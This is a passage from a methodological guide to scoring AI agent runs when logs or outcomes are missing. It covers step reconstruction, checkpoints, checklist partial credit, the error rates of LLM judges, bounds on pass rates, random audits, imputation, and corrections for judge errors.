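| It used only permitted means | The same, if the implication rests on what the environment enforces and not on the policy |
| It has the general skill | The same, for the steps that show how it got the result |
| It did no harm | A full record of every route to harm, or an environment that made the harm impossible |

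A step that probably happened but wasn't recorded earns no credit in a single run, although it can inform an estimate across many runs. Crediting such steps would reward an agent for its reputation. An agent that usually asks for consent would gain points whenever the harness lost a conversation, while one that seldom asks would not, so faulty logging would reinforce what the evaluator already believed. If a harmful act is only probable, or it is unknown whether one occurred, the evaluator can't claim that the agent did no harm, but can't record that it did harm either.

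An inference's grade also weakens when it rests on another inference. If an evaluator infers that the agent probably read the policy, and from this that it probably knew the baggage rule, the second conclusion is no stronger than the first. If four independent steps are each 90% likely, the chance that all four happened is only 66%.

Reconstructed steps must be visibly marked in the record. Rogge-Solti and colleagues mark each inserted event as artificial until staff correct it, because a single most likely value hides how uncertain it is. In an evaluation, each inserted step should also have its grade, the method, the log lines it rests on, the assumption it makes, and the name of the person or program that added it. These entries are safest in a separate file that refers to the original log and leaves it unchanged. Unmarked additions can mislead for a long time, as the grader's actions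 in HAL's airline records did. They are particularly dangerous when an LLM judge scores the run, because the judge cannot distinguish an inserted line of consent from one the customer wrote. If the provider later supplies the missing messages, the evaluator can replace the inserted steps with the real ones.

### Reruns and checkpoints

Running the agent on the task again doesn't recover the missing part of a run, because it produces a new run with its own decisions. In τ-bench, the instructions and the database's behavior stay the same between attempts, but the agent and the simulated customer generate new messages each time. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on an average attempt, but the chance that it solved a task on all eight attempts was only about 25%. The two figures would be equal if each rerun reproduced the original.

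The rerun may not use the same model. Weights can change without notice, and Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts, could by default serve consecutive calls at different numerical precisions.

Reruns show how often the agent takes a step. If it obtains consent in nine of ten reruns, it probably did so in the run with the gap. Evaluators can get a better estimate from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the environment and the agent's state, including the conversation so far. If they continue the run many times from a checkpoint saved just before the gap, they can see what the agent tends to do in that exact situation, though not what it did in the original run.

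Checkpoints are most valuable for finding out why a run failed. A log may show an error followed by a failure, but the agent might have failed without the error. Kapoor and colleagues faced this problem throughout their log analysis. On CORE-Bench, for instance, agents succeeded in 28.8% of runs in which they recovered from a failed file search, compared with 9.7% of other runs. Recovering may help, or stronger models may be better at both recovering and finishing. Kapoor and colleagues say that finding the cause would require saving the state at each point of failure and replaying the run with the error corrected, which was beyond their budget.

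Suppose an airline agent misreads the customer's membership tier and later fails the task. The evaluator restores the checkpoint just after the mistake, corrects the tier and runs the agent from there 20 times. The evaluator then runs it another 20 times from the same point without the correction. If 14 of the corrected runs succeed and 3 of the others do, the mistake lowered the chance of success from that point by about 55 percentage points. If the figures are 4 and 3, correcting the mistake makes little difference, and something later in the run is probably at fault. The uncorrected runs are essential because an agent that failed once might well succeed on a second try without the correction.

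The result applies to that state and that correction. A clumsy correction could also give the agent a hint it would not otherwise have had. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the evaluator may be unable to restore the agent's state fully, and the continued runs would start from a slightly different state.

HAL's runs cost about $40,000 in total, or roughly $1.84 each. At that rate, forty continuations of one failure could cost up to $74, and doing this for a thousand failures could cost more than all of HAL's runs combined. Saving checkpoints is usually much cheaper than continuing runs from them, so an evaluator with a small budget can save them throughout and run the comparison only for failures whose cause would change a conclusion.

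## Giving partial credit when evidence for some steps is missing

When an evaluator can't reconstruct some steps, they can still score the rest of the run by splitting the task into requirements and judging each one separately. The evaluator marks a requirement "yes" if the evidence shows that the agent met it, "no" if the evidence shows that the agent didn't, and "abstain" if the evidence is inconclusive. The run's evidence coverage is the share of requirements marked "yes" or "no".

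Suppose an airline task has ten requirements, and the harness kept the final database but lost part of the conversation. The database shows the right flight for the right passenger, so those two requirements get a yes. It also shows a charge for the wrong number of bags, so that requirement gets a no. Another requirement is that the customer agreed before the booking, and it gets an abstain because that exchange is missing. Across all ten requirements, the count is five yes, two no and three abstain, so coverage is 0.70.

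### What each scoring rule rewards

The evaluator still has to decide what to do with the three abstentions.

| Treatment | Calculation | Score | What it assumes about the undecided requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 5 / (5 + 2) | 0.71 | The agent met them at the same rate as the others |
| Count them as failures | 5 / 10 | 0.50 | The agent met none of them |
| Report bounds | 5 / 10 to (5 + 3) / 10 | 0.50 to 0.80 | Nothing |

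Dropping abstentions is reasonable if evidence goes missing at random, but it can favor an agent that leaves little evidence. Suppose a second agent makes the same two mistakes, but the evidence of both is missing. It has five yes, zero no and five abstain, so it scores 1.00 instead of 0.71. A run with one yes and nine abstentions would also score 1.00.

Counting abstentions as failures removes this advantage, since both agents now score 0.50. But it penalizes an agent for every gap in the harness's log and favors scaffolds that print a lot of output. The rule is fair when producing the evidence is part of the task, such as when the instructions tell the agent to save its test results.

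The bounds are 0.50 to 0.80 for the first agent and 0.50 to 1.00 for the second. They rightly don't rank the two, because the evidence doesn't show that either did better. The bounds assume that the verdicts the grader did reach are right. If one of the five yes verdicts is wrong, the true score could be as low as 0.40.

Partial credit suits claims about how much of a task an agent completed, but not claims about whether it used only permitted methods, because an agent that breaks one rule out of ten has still broken a rule.

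### Writing the requirements

A flawed list of requirements can also make a score wrong, because the list sets the denominator. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes several faults in lists written by language models. Some lists included requirements that were not in the task, so agents lost points for ignoring them. Other lists caused agents to lose points several times for one mistake. For instance, an agent that picks the wrong product may also fail the requirements about price and delivery.

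Rosset and colleagues write the list of requirements from the task alone, because when one model call both wrote the list and scored the run, the model tailored the requirements to what the agent had done.

They also mark some requirements as conditional. If a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic, only one of the two purchases can apply. The evaluator should drop the other from the denominator, because that run never required it. This differs from an abstention. If the log doesn't show whether the shop had organic blueberries, the evaluator can't tell which purchase was required, and should not drop either just because evidence is missing.

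### Grounded Checklist Partial Credit

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) presents GCPC, a method for benchmarks that already have saved logs and an official pass-or-fail check. People write the general rules for a good checklist once, and a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) applies them to each task. The model is given the task's instruction and the official tests' code, but no runs, outcomes or reference solution.

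Every item must quote the instruction word for word and state how to verify it. A program confirms that the quotation appears in the instruction and that any test cited in the item exists. The researchers review and regenerate checklists that fail, then freeze the final version before scoring begins. This produced 713 items, 4 to 15 per task, for SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks that tests whether written know-how helps agents. Existing tests cover 82.3% of the items, 14.9% need a test that nobody has written yet, and 2.8% need a judgment. The checks show that each item comes from the task, but not that the checklist includes everything the task requires.

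A model from a different company (GPT-5.4-mini) then reads the checklist and one log, and marks each item yes, no or abstain. Only tool outputs and file contents displayed in the log count as evidence. The agent's own claims don't count. If Y is the number of yes verdicts and N the number of no verdicts,

GCPC = Y / (Y + N).

This rule drops abstentions, so it has the weakness described above. Qin and colleagues report evidence coverage next to the score and separately handle runs that contain only abstentions. They also report a measure called Perfect, which is 1 if none of the items is marked "no". A run with one "yes" and nine abstentions would get full marks on both GCPC and Perfect, so readers could spot the problem only from its coverage of 0.10.

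#### Adding the official outcome

After the judge finishes, a script can add the official result as one extra item. If the run passed, the script also changes every item backed by an existing test to a yes, because those tests ran on the agent's saved work. If the run failed, the script leaves the judge's verdicts unchanged, since an overall failure doesn't show which requirement the agent missed.

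If existing tests back all ten items in the airline example, an official pass raises the score of 0.71 to 1.00 (11 out of 11), and an official failure lowers it to about 0.63 (5 out of 8).

Crediting test-backed items is sound for claims about the outcome if the tests are good and the agent couldn't alter them. But it overrides the judge's two "no" verdicts, so an evaluator should first check any item where the judge and the test disagree. The judge may have misread the log, or the test may be too lax. An evaluator who saves each test's result, not just the overall verdict, can also settle many abstentions in failed runs.

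#### How well the scores work

Qin and colleagues first tested whether GCPC could separate passing runs from failing ones using only the logs. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give 0.5. GCPC reached 0.689, compared with 0.619 when the same model gave each run a single overall score. A list of five generic questions did no better than the overall score, at 0.613.

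The checklist's advantage over the overall score is uncertain. On runs that both methods scored, the paper reports a paired gain of 0.056, with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.118. (The two AUCs differ by 0.070, however.) The estimate favors the checklist, but the interval includes zero, so there may be no difference.

A second measure, separation, is the average score of passing runs minus that of failing runs. It was 0.121 from the logs alone and 0.338 after the script added the official outcome. Most of that increase arises because the official outcome both feeds into the score and determines which runs count as passing, and Qin and colleagues don't count it as evidence that the method works.

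Recoding every abstention as a failure raised the separation further, from 0.338 to 0.445. The paper rejects this rule despite the higher separation, because it treats a lack of evidence as evidence of failure. The crediting step also gives the recoding an unfair advantage. In a passing run, most items are backed by tests and become a yes, so few abstentions remain to recode, while in a failing run all the abstentions remain. The recoding therefore mostly lowers the scores of runs that have already failed the official check.

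People also had trouble judging runs from the logs. Five annotators read 96 runs without seeing the official results and gave passing runs an average of 8.86 out of 10 for progress, compared with 7.88 for failing runs. The logs often didn't show the state of the finished work, which the official tests examined.

When the annotators compared runs of the same task, GCPC agreed with their preferences 73.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the single overall score. Adding the official outcome lowered GCPC's agreement to 65.6%. The annotators hadn't seen the outcome, so this drop doesn't mean that it made the scores worse.

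The method is more useful on some benchmarks than on others. Qin and colleagues compared one passing and one failing run per task on two further benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks, the passing run scored higher in 40 of 69 pairs, lower in 2 and the same in 27. On SWE-bench, 58 of 74 pairs tied, and the judge abstained on 42.1% of the items. In one SWE-bench pair, both runs scored 1.00 because they met all three requirements taken from the bug report. Only the official tests showed that one fix was wrong.

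The method can still find differences that a pass rate misses. In 879 pairs of SkillsBench runs, the agent failed both with and without the written know-how. GCPC rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. Some of these changes are probably luck, because an agent's work varies between attempts, but each change points to particular requirements that an evaluator can check.

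### What judges of web agents see

An LLM judge can only use the evidence it receives. This limit is easy to study with web agents, because a long run may produce more than a hundred screenshots and judges differ in how many they receive.

In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks, then tested 12 LLM judges against those labels. Most judges read the agent's actions and reasoning but saw only the final page. None had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures according to the experts. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column, but the agent opened one from the first row. The judge accepted the agent's description of where the product was.

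These judges were even worse at detecting harm. When one based on GPT-4o mini flagged a run for unwanted side effects, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. Giving this judge more evidence didn't reliably help. Its precision on task success was 64.5% with the final screenshot and 62.1% with the screenshot and a text version of the page.

The benchmarks' own rules, by contrast, were too strict. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognized only 55.9% of successful runs. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

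#### Choosing which screenshots to show

A judge given only the last screenshot can miss a filter that the agent set, or failed to set, ten pages earlier, but with every screenshot it may overlook the one that matters. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) address both problems with a judge called WebJudge. It lists the key points of the task, rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance, and then uses the highest-rated screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent completed the task. They tested it on Online-Mind2Web, their set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

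When all three judges used the same underlying model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 79.5% for a judge given the last screenshot and 78.7% for one given every screenshot. Agreement fell sharply for the two simpler judges as runs got longer, but held up fairly well for WebJudge up to about 80 steps.

A judge's rate of agreement with people can make it look better than it is. Four of the six agents in this comparison succeeded in about 30% of their runs, so a judge that failed everything would have agreed with people on about 70% of those runs. Counting wrong passes and wrong fails separately is more informative. Rosset and colleagues did this for 106 Online-Mind2Web runs labeled by outside annotators. All three judges in the table use GPT-5.2.

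| Judge | What it sees | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All screenshots up to a limit, and the final answer | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | A few screenshots chosen for the whole task, and the actions | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier (their own) | Screenshots chosen for each requirement, the actions and the final answer | 8% | 31% |

A judge that chooses screenshots for each requirement is less likely to drop the only one that could show whether a requirement was met. The Universal Verifier also uses better checklists and several more passes over the run, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of choosing screenshots this way. The model matters too, as the first two judges passed 60% and 40% of the failed runs when using their usual older models. The reported rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 runs were successes, so the figures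 in the last column are rough.

A judge that must answer pass or fail makes one of two errors when evidence is missing. A lenient judge credits steps it can't see, while a strict judge fails them, much like counting abstentions as failures. Letting the judge abstain at least shows where evidence is missing.

Human labels have limits too. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasons, the annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes they had missed, or deferred to a confident explanation.

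Anyone who publishes scores from a judge should also publish the judge's errors on a human-labeled sample. *StructAgent* (2026), for example, reports that its judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14. Although 21 verdicts were wrong, the errors partly canceled, so the judged success rate was only 4.7 percentage points too low. Evaluators can also use the separate counts to correct a pass rate for the judge's errors.

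#### Adding evidence that screenshots lack

Some mistakes hardly show on a screen. If an agent types two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells, the result looks almost the same. *OpenComputer* (2026) scores 120 desktop tasks against the same checklists, both with an LLM judge that reads screenshots and with code that reads the application's saved state. The code's overall verdict matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, while the LLM judge's matched it on 95.

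That comparison somewhat favors the code, because the benchmark leaves out tasks that code couldn't fully check, such as those that depend on whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes. The code's checks also agreed with people on only 85.2% of the same tasks before an automatic procedure found and fixed errors in them. Even so, when the application stores the answer, reading it directly is usually better than inferring it from a picture.

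*WebRetriever* (2026) adds evidence from the requests that a web page sends while the agent uses it. These requests can show whether a search applied the filter that the agent selected. The judge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 97.0% of Online-Mind2Web runs by three agents, compared with 84.7% to 87.2% for versions of WebJudge. The new judge also used a different model, so the requests may not explain the whole gain. The developers reported these figures themselves.

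### Testing whether the judge uses the evidence

A judge may be given the right evidence and still base its verdict on something else. To test for this, Qin and colleagues took 218 items that the judge had marked yes, replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but wrong value everywhere it appeared in the logs, and ran the judge again. The verdict changed to no in 73.5% of cases, and to either no or abstain in 78.1%.

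The judge still answered yes in about a fifth of the cases, even though the evidence for that answer was gone. An evaluator can easily run the same test on a pilot, since it needs only logs that the judge has already scored. The test detects a judge that gives credit without evidence. Removing the evidence without replacing it would instead test whether the judge abstains when it should.

Swapping the judge is another useful check. When Qin and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4-mini with Claude Haiku 4.5, the rank correlation between the two judges' log-only scores was 0.615. Including the official outcome raised it to 0.916, partly because both sets of scores then contained the same result. Two judges can therefore appear to agree mainly because both were given the same outcome.

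#### What a process score adds

A judge may read a log well and still add nothing to what the evaluator already knows. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, asked whether a score for the quality of an agent's work predicts anything that the visible outcome and the cost do not. In 1,255 runs over 158 tasks, agents wrote tests for known but unfixed bugs in Python projects. The visible outcome was whether the agent's test ran and whether it failed on the faulty code, as it should.

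The researchers hid the result of a stricter check from both agents and judges. Under this check, a good test also had to pass once the developers' real fix was in place and keep failing after an unrelated change. Only 208 runs (16.6%) met this standard.

The visible outcome and the cost together predicted the hidden result with an AUC of 0.826. Five Qwen3 judges then rated each run for qualities such as how specific the test was to the bug. Adding the ratings of the largest judge, with 32 billion parameters, raised the AUC by 0.050 (interval 0.020 to 0.081). The four smaller judges each added between 0.014 and 0.023, and all their intervals included zero. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma judge added 0.049 in a separate comparison, so the result isn't limited to one model. Yan and colleagues tested no frontier models and can't say where the size threshold lies, or whether size itself is the cause.

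Simple counts captured most of what the judge added to the prediction. When the prediction already included eight of them, such as how many files the agent read and whether it ran its own test, the largest judge added only 0.020. These counts require only a complete tool log, so an evaluator should try them before paying for a judge. The judge also helped much more with the weakest agent, adding 0.110 on its runs. It added no more than 0.020 on runs by the other two agents, with intervals that include zero.

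When the researchers told the largest judge the visible outcome, its ratings alone predicted the hidden result better, with an AUC of 0.831 instead of 0.728. Most of that gain came from information the evaluator already had, which supports GCPC's practice of adding the official result only after the judge has finished.

Hiding every tool output, by contrast, had no clear effect on the largest judge. Yan and colleagues warn that the judge may have been relying on the agent's own account, which was not hidden. An evaluator should therefore be suspicious of a score that stays the same when the evidence is removed.

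### Scoring the trace with fixed rules

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) scores agents without a judge. Before scoring, an evaluator prepares a file, called a contract, that states the right answer, the places the agent had to search, and the evidence it was allowed to use. A program then compares the contract with the agent's answer and its recorded tool calls. The same contract, answer, and tool calls always produce the same score.

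The method covers three kinds of question. One asks whether something is absent, such as a report that nobody wrote, and the agent must look in the right places before saying so. Another asks what a particular employee could have known on a given date, so the agent must not use later or restricted documents. The third asks whether one event led to another. The program gives one score for the answer, A, and one for the route, T, and combines them as

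S = (w_A × A + w_T × T) × (1 − v)²,

where v is the rate of rule violations among the recorded tool calls. For questions about absence, w_A is 0.3 and w_T is 0.7.

In one example, the agent had to say whether an employee had created a certain page. It said no without ever opening the page, which did exist. Its answer scored 0 and its route scored 0.273, for a total of 0.191. Two LLM judges gave the same response 0.90 and 0.85.

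The contrast is weaker evidence against LLM judges than it seems, because the judges had only the question and the agent's written answer, not the tool calls or the correct answer. The agent's answer was wrong, so simply comparing it with the correct one would also have caught the failure. The example does show that, without the log, a judge can't tell a real search from a description of one.

Because v is a rate, harmless calls weaken the violation penalty. One forbidden access in four calls multiplies the score by 0.56, while one in forty multiplies it by 0.95. To check whether the agent stayed within its permissions, an evaluator should count the violations rather than rely on the combined score.

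Fixed rules also need more from the log than a judge does:

- a record of every search and retrieval, including what each one returned;
- an identifier and a date for every document, so the program can tell what the agent used and whether it existed yet;
- the access rules that applied to each person;
- a list of the places where the answer could be.

Flynt obtains the first of these with an adapter, a piece of code that records tool calls from inside the agent's framework. The method can't score an agent without an adapter. Even with one, evidence already in the prompt doesn't appear as a retrieval.

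GroundEval has no abstain verdict for gaps in the trace. If the adapter misses a search, the program scores the run as if the agent had never searched, and it makes the same mistake every time. If a planted search through some route doesn't appear in the trace, evaluators should count a missing search by that route as an abstain and widen the bounds to match.

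## Computing a result when some runs have no known outcome

Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know whether a whole run passed. In the HAL airline results that Liu re-examined, the Generalist scaffold had a published accuracy of 0.30 on the tasks that use the database, but only 51% of the scaffold's runs overall had been graded. HAL stored the rest as zeros. If the graded share was about the same on the database tasks, the accuracy depends heavily on how the ungraded runs are counted.

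| Treatment of ungraded runs | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (as published) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Drop them | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Report bounds | 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.49 | 0.30 to 0.79 |
| Grade them offline | Replay the agent's own calls | 0.43 |

The offline grades imply that roughly a quarter of the ungraded runs passed, compared with about 59% of the graded ones. Counting the ungraded runs as failures therefore gave a figure that was far too low, and dropping them would have given one that was far too high.

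The two groups differ because grading depended on how the agent ended the conversation. A transfer to a human triggered the grader, while the Generalist's closing message usually didn't. The ungraded runs had a median of only nine actions, so a step limit didn't cut them off. An agent that transfers the customer is often in a different situation from one that treats the task as finished, so the graded runs were not a representative sample of all runs.

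Across the nine models that HAL ran under both scaffolds, Liu's figures imply a published accuracy of about 0.28 for the Generalist and 0.41 for Tool-Calling. Grading every run closed this 13-point gap. Bounds would have shown from the start that the gap was not established, because 0.41 lies inside the Generalist's range of 0.28 to 0.77. No single correction factor would have worked for every model, because DeepSeek-V3 rose from 0.17 to 0.37 while GPT-4.1 rose only from 0.20 to 0.27.

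Most of the recovered passes needed no change to the database, so the 0.43 figure is weaker evidence of skill than the size of the correction suggests.

### Missing at random and missing not at random

Whether an evaluator can safely drop unknown runs depends on why their outcomes are missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out the conditions under which an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* describes the three categories that came out of this work. Applied to agent runs, they are:

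- Missing completely at random: every run has the same chance of losing its outcome, as when a faulty disk destroys a random tenth of the results.
- Missing at random: the chance depends only on facts that the evaluator has recorded, such as the task or the scaffold.
- Missing not at random: the chance depends on the outcome itself, even among runs that look the same in those recorded facts.

Let y be 1 if a run passed and 0 if it failed, z be 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if it isn't, and v stand for the recorded facts. Missing at random then means that

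P(y = 1 | v, z = 0) = P(y = 1 | v, z = 1).

In words, among runs with the same recorded facts, those with unknown outcomes passed as often as those with known ones.

In a hypothetical set of 200 runs, 92 passed, 68 failed and 40 have no known outcome. Dropping the 40 gives a pass rate of 92 / 160, or 57.5%. But half of the runs were on short tasks and half on long ones, and all 40 unknown runs were on long tasks. The agent passed 70 of the short runs (70%) and 22 of the 60 long runs with known outcomes (about 37%). If outcomes are missing at random given task length, the unknown runs also passed about 37% of the time. The estimated pass rate for all 200 runs is then the average of 70% and 37%, or about 53%.

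Even this estimate may be too high, because the agent's own behavior often causes both the failure and the missing outcome. An agent that starts a job too large for the machine's memory may crash the container and fail the task. An agent that is making no progress is more likely to hit a time limit. Some runs with missing outcomes are successes, though, as when an agent finishes the work but runs out of time while checking it.

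The grader for Terminal-Bench 2.1, an updated set of command-line tasks, also tests whatever a timed-out agent left behind. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11.8% of graded timeouts pass. Seventeen of the 19 agents in the study passed at least 40% of trials on the benchmark's previous version, so timed-out runs do much worse than runs in general. Dropping them would inflate the scores, and automatically giving them zero would count some passes as failures.

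Outcomes lost to infrastructure failures, such as a provider outage, are closer to missing at random. These failures are also common. When Buchanan and colleagues analyzed why agents fail, they excluded runner failures, sandbox crashes and similar errors, which made up about 27% of their initial trials. A long run is more likely to hit an outage than a short one, so the evaluator should still compare runs on the same task. An error's label also doesn't establish its cause, since the agent may have caused a "sandbox crash".

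Rerunning a crashed run until it finishes doesn't solve the problem. If an agent passes 50% of its runs, fails 30% and crashes in the other 20% through its own mistakes, repeating every crashed run until it finishes gives a pass rate of 50 / 80, or 62.5%, the same as dropping the crashes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reran every attempt in which a single model call took more than 90 minutes (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). That is reasonable if the provider's servers caused the delay, but less so if the model was stuck.

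Evaluators cannot tell from the data which category applies. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, points out that the observed data cannot refute the missing-at-random assumption, because the known outcomes give no information about the unknown ones. Evaluators can defend the assumption only with evidence about why the outcomes are missing, such as an outage that stopped every run at the same minute.

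### Bounds on a pass rate

Without any assumption about the missing outcomes, the evaluator can still calculate bounds. If k is the share of runs with a known outcome, a is the pass rate among them and u is the unknown pass rate of the rest, the overall rate is

ak + u(1 − k).

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the rate lies between ak and ak + (1 − k). For the 200 runs, the lower bound is 0.575 × 0.80 = 46% and the upper bound is 46% + 20% = 66%. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of unknown runs, here 20 percentage points.

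These bounds describe only the 200 runs. Estimates of the agent's performance on further runs must also allow for chance, and a rough 95% interval that covers both chance and the missing outcomes is about 39% to 73%. More runs would reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but the 20-point gap between the bounds would remain if a fifth of the new runs also lost their outcomes.

Many statisticians have found such bounds too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys in 1953 and gave them up because the results were often very conservative. Manski answers with what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions become stronger. Horowitz and Manski (1995) had already shown that a survey with missing answers can usually give a single figure only under untestable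 assumptions, though it can still give bounds. Wide bounds therefore fairly describe what an evaluator knows before making any assumptions, and they show how much of a narrower result comes from the assumptions behind it.

Knowing why outcomes are missing can narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (Jiang and Ding, 2018) does this in a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi. The evaluator in the example might find that 15 of the 40 unknown runs crashed before the agent had changed anything, on tasks that require a change to pass. Those 15 runs are failures, so the upper bound falls from 66% to 58.5%. To do this, the evaluator needs a log of when and why each run stopped.

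Some benchmarks publish only the lower bound. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, counts crashed runs and missing results as failures. It calls this conservative because the rule penalizes models that crash. The rule is cautious for claims that an agent can do something useful. But if an evaluator wants to show that a model cannot carry out a dangerous task, counting missing runs as failures makes the model look safer, so the upper bound is the cautious figure. The rule also isn't cautious for comparing agents, since it favors whichever agent has fewer missing runs.

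### Auditing a random sample

Investigating a random sample of the unknown runs is usually better than arguing about assumptions. The evaluator grades the sampled runs by the same rule as the runs with known outcomes. This may mean replaying the agent's calls, testing a saved copy of its work or asking people to read the log, depending on what data survives.

In the example, the evaluator audits 20 of the 40 unknown runs and finds 6 passes. If 30% of all 40 passed, that makes 12, and the overall estimate is

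(92 + 12) / 200 = 52%.

The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be off by chance, is

(40 / 200) × √[(0.3 × 0.7 / 19) × (1 − 20 / 40)] ≈ 0.015.

The first factor is small because the audit concerns only a fifth of the runs. The last factor accounts for the audit having revealed half of the unknown outcomes. An error of 1.5 points gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 55%, compared with the earlier bounds of 46% to 66%. Without the extrapolation, the bounds still narrow to 49% to 59%, because there are now 98 known passes and only 20 unknown runs.

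The 1.5 points cover only the uncertainty from the audit. If the 200 runs are a sample used to estimate the agent's performance on similar tasks, the standard error is about 3.8 points. Knowing every outcome would only lower it to about 3.5 points, so auditing the other 20 runs would help little compared with adding more tasks.

The sample has to be random. An evaluator who audits the 20 runs with the best logs learns the pass rate of runs with good logs, which may differ from the pass rate of the others. Some audited runs may also be impossible to grade. If the audit finds 6 passes, 10 failures and 4 runs that nobody can grade, the pass rate in the sample is between 30% and 50%, and the overall estimate becomes a range of 52% to 56%. Replacing those 4 runs with ones that are easier to grade would bring back the bias that the audit was meant to remove.

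Liu graded all the ungraded airline runs, which is better than auditing a random sample and took little effort because a program could do it. Random audits are for cases where grading each run takes someone an hour.

### Filling in outcomes and testing the assumption

If nobody can grade the unknown runs, an evaluator can fill in plausible outcomes, which statisticians call imputation. The simplest version fills in the same value for every unknown run, as *SpatialBench* does with its failures. A better version estimates each outcome from similar runs with known outcomes. In the example, each unknown run was on a long task, so the evaluator gives it a 37% chance of having passed.

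Multiple imputation fills in the unknown outcomes many times, because a single set treated as real would hide the uncertainty. Each time, a program draws a pass rate for long tasks from the range that the 60 known runs support, uses it to draw a pass or a fail for each of the 40 unknown runs, and computes the overall rate. The results center on about 53%, with a spread of roughly 2 points. Every repetition assumes that the unknown long runs were like the known ones, so the spread doesn't include any error from that assumption.

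A sensitivity analysis varies that assumption. For the 200 runs, the overall pass rate is 46% plus one-fifth of the pass rate among the runs with unknown outcomes.

| Assumed pass rate of unknown runs | Reason for considering it | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | All of them failed | 46% |
| 26% | Slightly under half the rate of known runs, as in Liu's airline data | 51% |
| 37% | Same as known runs on long tasks | 53% |
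| 57.5% | Same as all known runs | 57.5% |
| 100% | All of them passed | 66% |

Working backward from the claim often helps. The agent passed more than half of its runs if more than 20% of the unknown ones passed, which seems likely under most of the assumptions in the table. It passed more than 60% only if more than 70% of the unknown runs passed, which would mean the crashed runs on long tasks went better than the finished runs on short ones. An evaluator could defend the claim that the agent passed more than half, while stating what it depends on, but not the claim that it passed more than 60%.

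The range of assumptions needs a reason, preferably one written down before anyone sees the scores. The 26% figure shows how far unknown runs can differ from known ones, but it comes from one scaffold on one benchmark, so it is a poor default for other tests.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

A run's known verdict can also be wrong, which is a particular problem when an LLM judge grades the run. An evaluator who knows how often the judge errs in each direction can correct the overall pass rate without finding the individual mistakes.

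Sensitivity is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of failed runs that it fails. If p is the true pass rate and q is the rate the judge reports, then

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the successes that the judge recognized, and the second is the failures that it wrongly passed. Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which its authors published in 1978:

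p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 passes 62% of an agent's runs. The corrected success rate is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.75 = 56%. As a check, if 56 of 100 runs succeeded, the judge would pass about 53 of those 56 and about 9 of the 44 failures, for a total of 62.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to LLM judges and show that the direction of the error depends on the true pass rate. An imperfect judge tends to overestimate weak agents, because they produce many failures that it can pass by mistake, and to underestimate strong ones. The judge in the example gives too high a figure when an agent's true pass rate is below 80% and too low a figure when it is above 80%.

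People have to label some runs to measure the two error rates, and those measurements are uncertain too. With n judged runs, m₁ labeled successes and m₀ labeled failures, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + p² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)².

With 200 judged runs and 50 labels of each kind, the corrected figure has a standard error of about 6 points. The uncorrected 62% has a smaller standard error, 3.4 points, but it estimates the wrong quantity. Judging thousands more runs would only reduce the corrected figure's error to about 4 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind would reduce the uncertainty most, which in this example is labels of failed runs.

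*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) follows the full procedure in a study of reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review items were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (its specificity). To get confidence intervals, the researchers resampled both the papers and GPT-5.4's error rates 10,000 times. They acknowledge that the correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs.

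The correction applies only to runs that the judge has scored. If the judge scored 160 of 200 runs and passed 62% of those 160, the corrected number of passes is about 90, and the bounds on the pass rate for all 200 runs are 45% and 65%.

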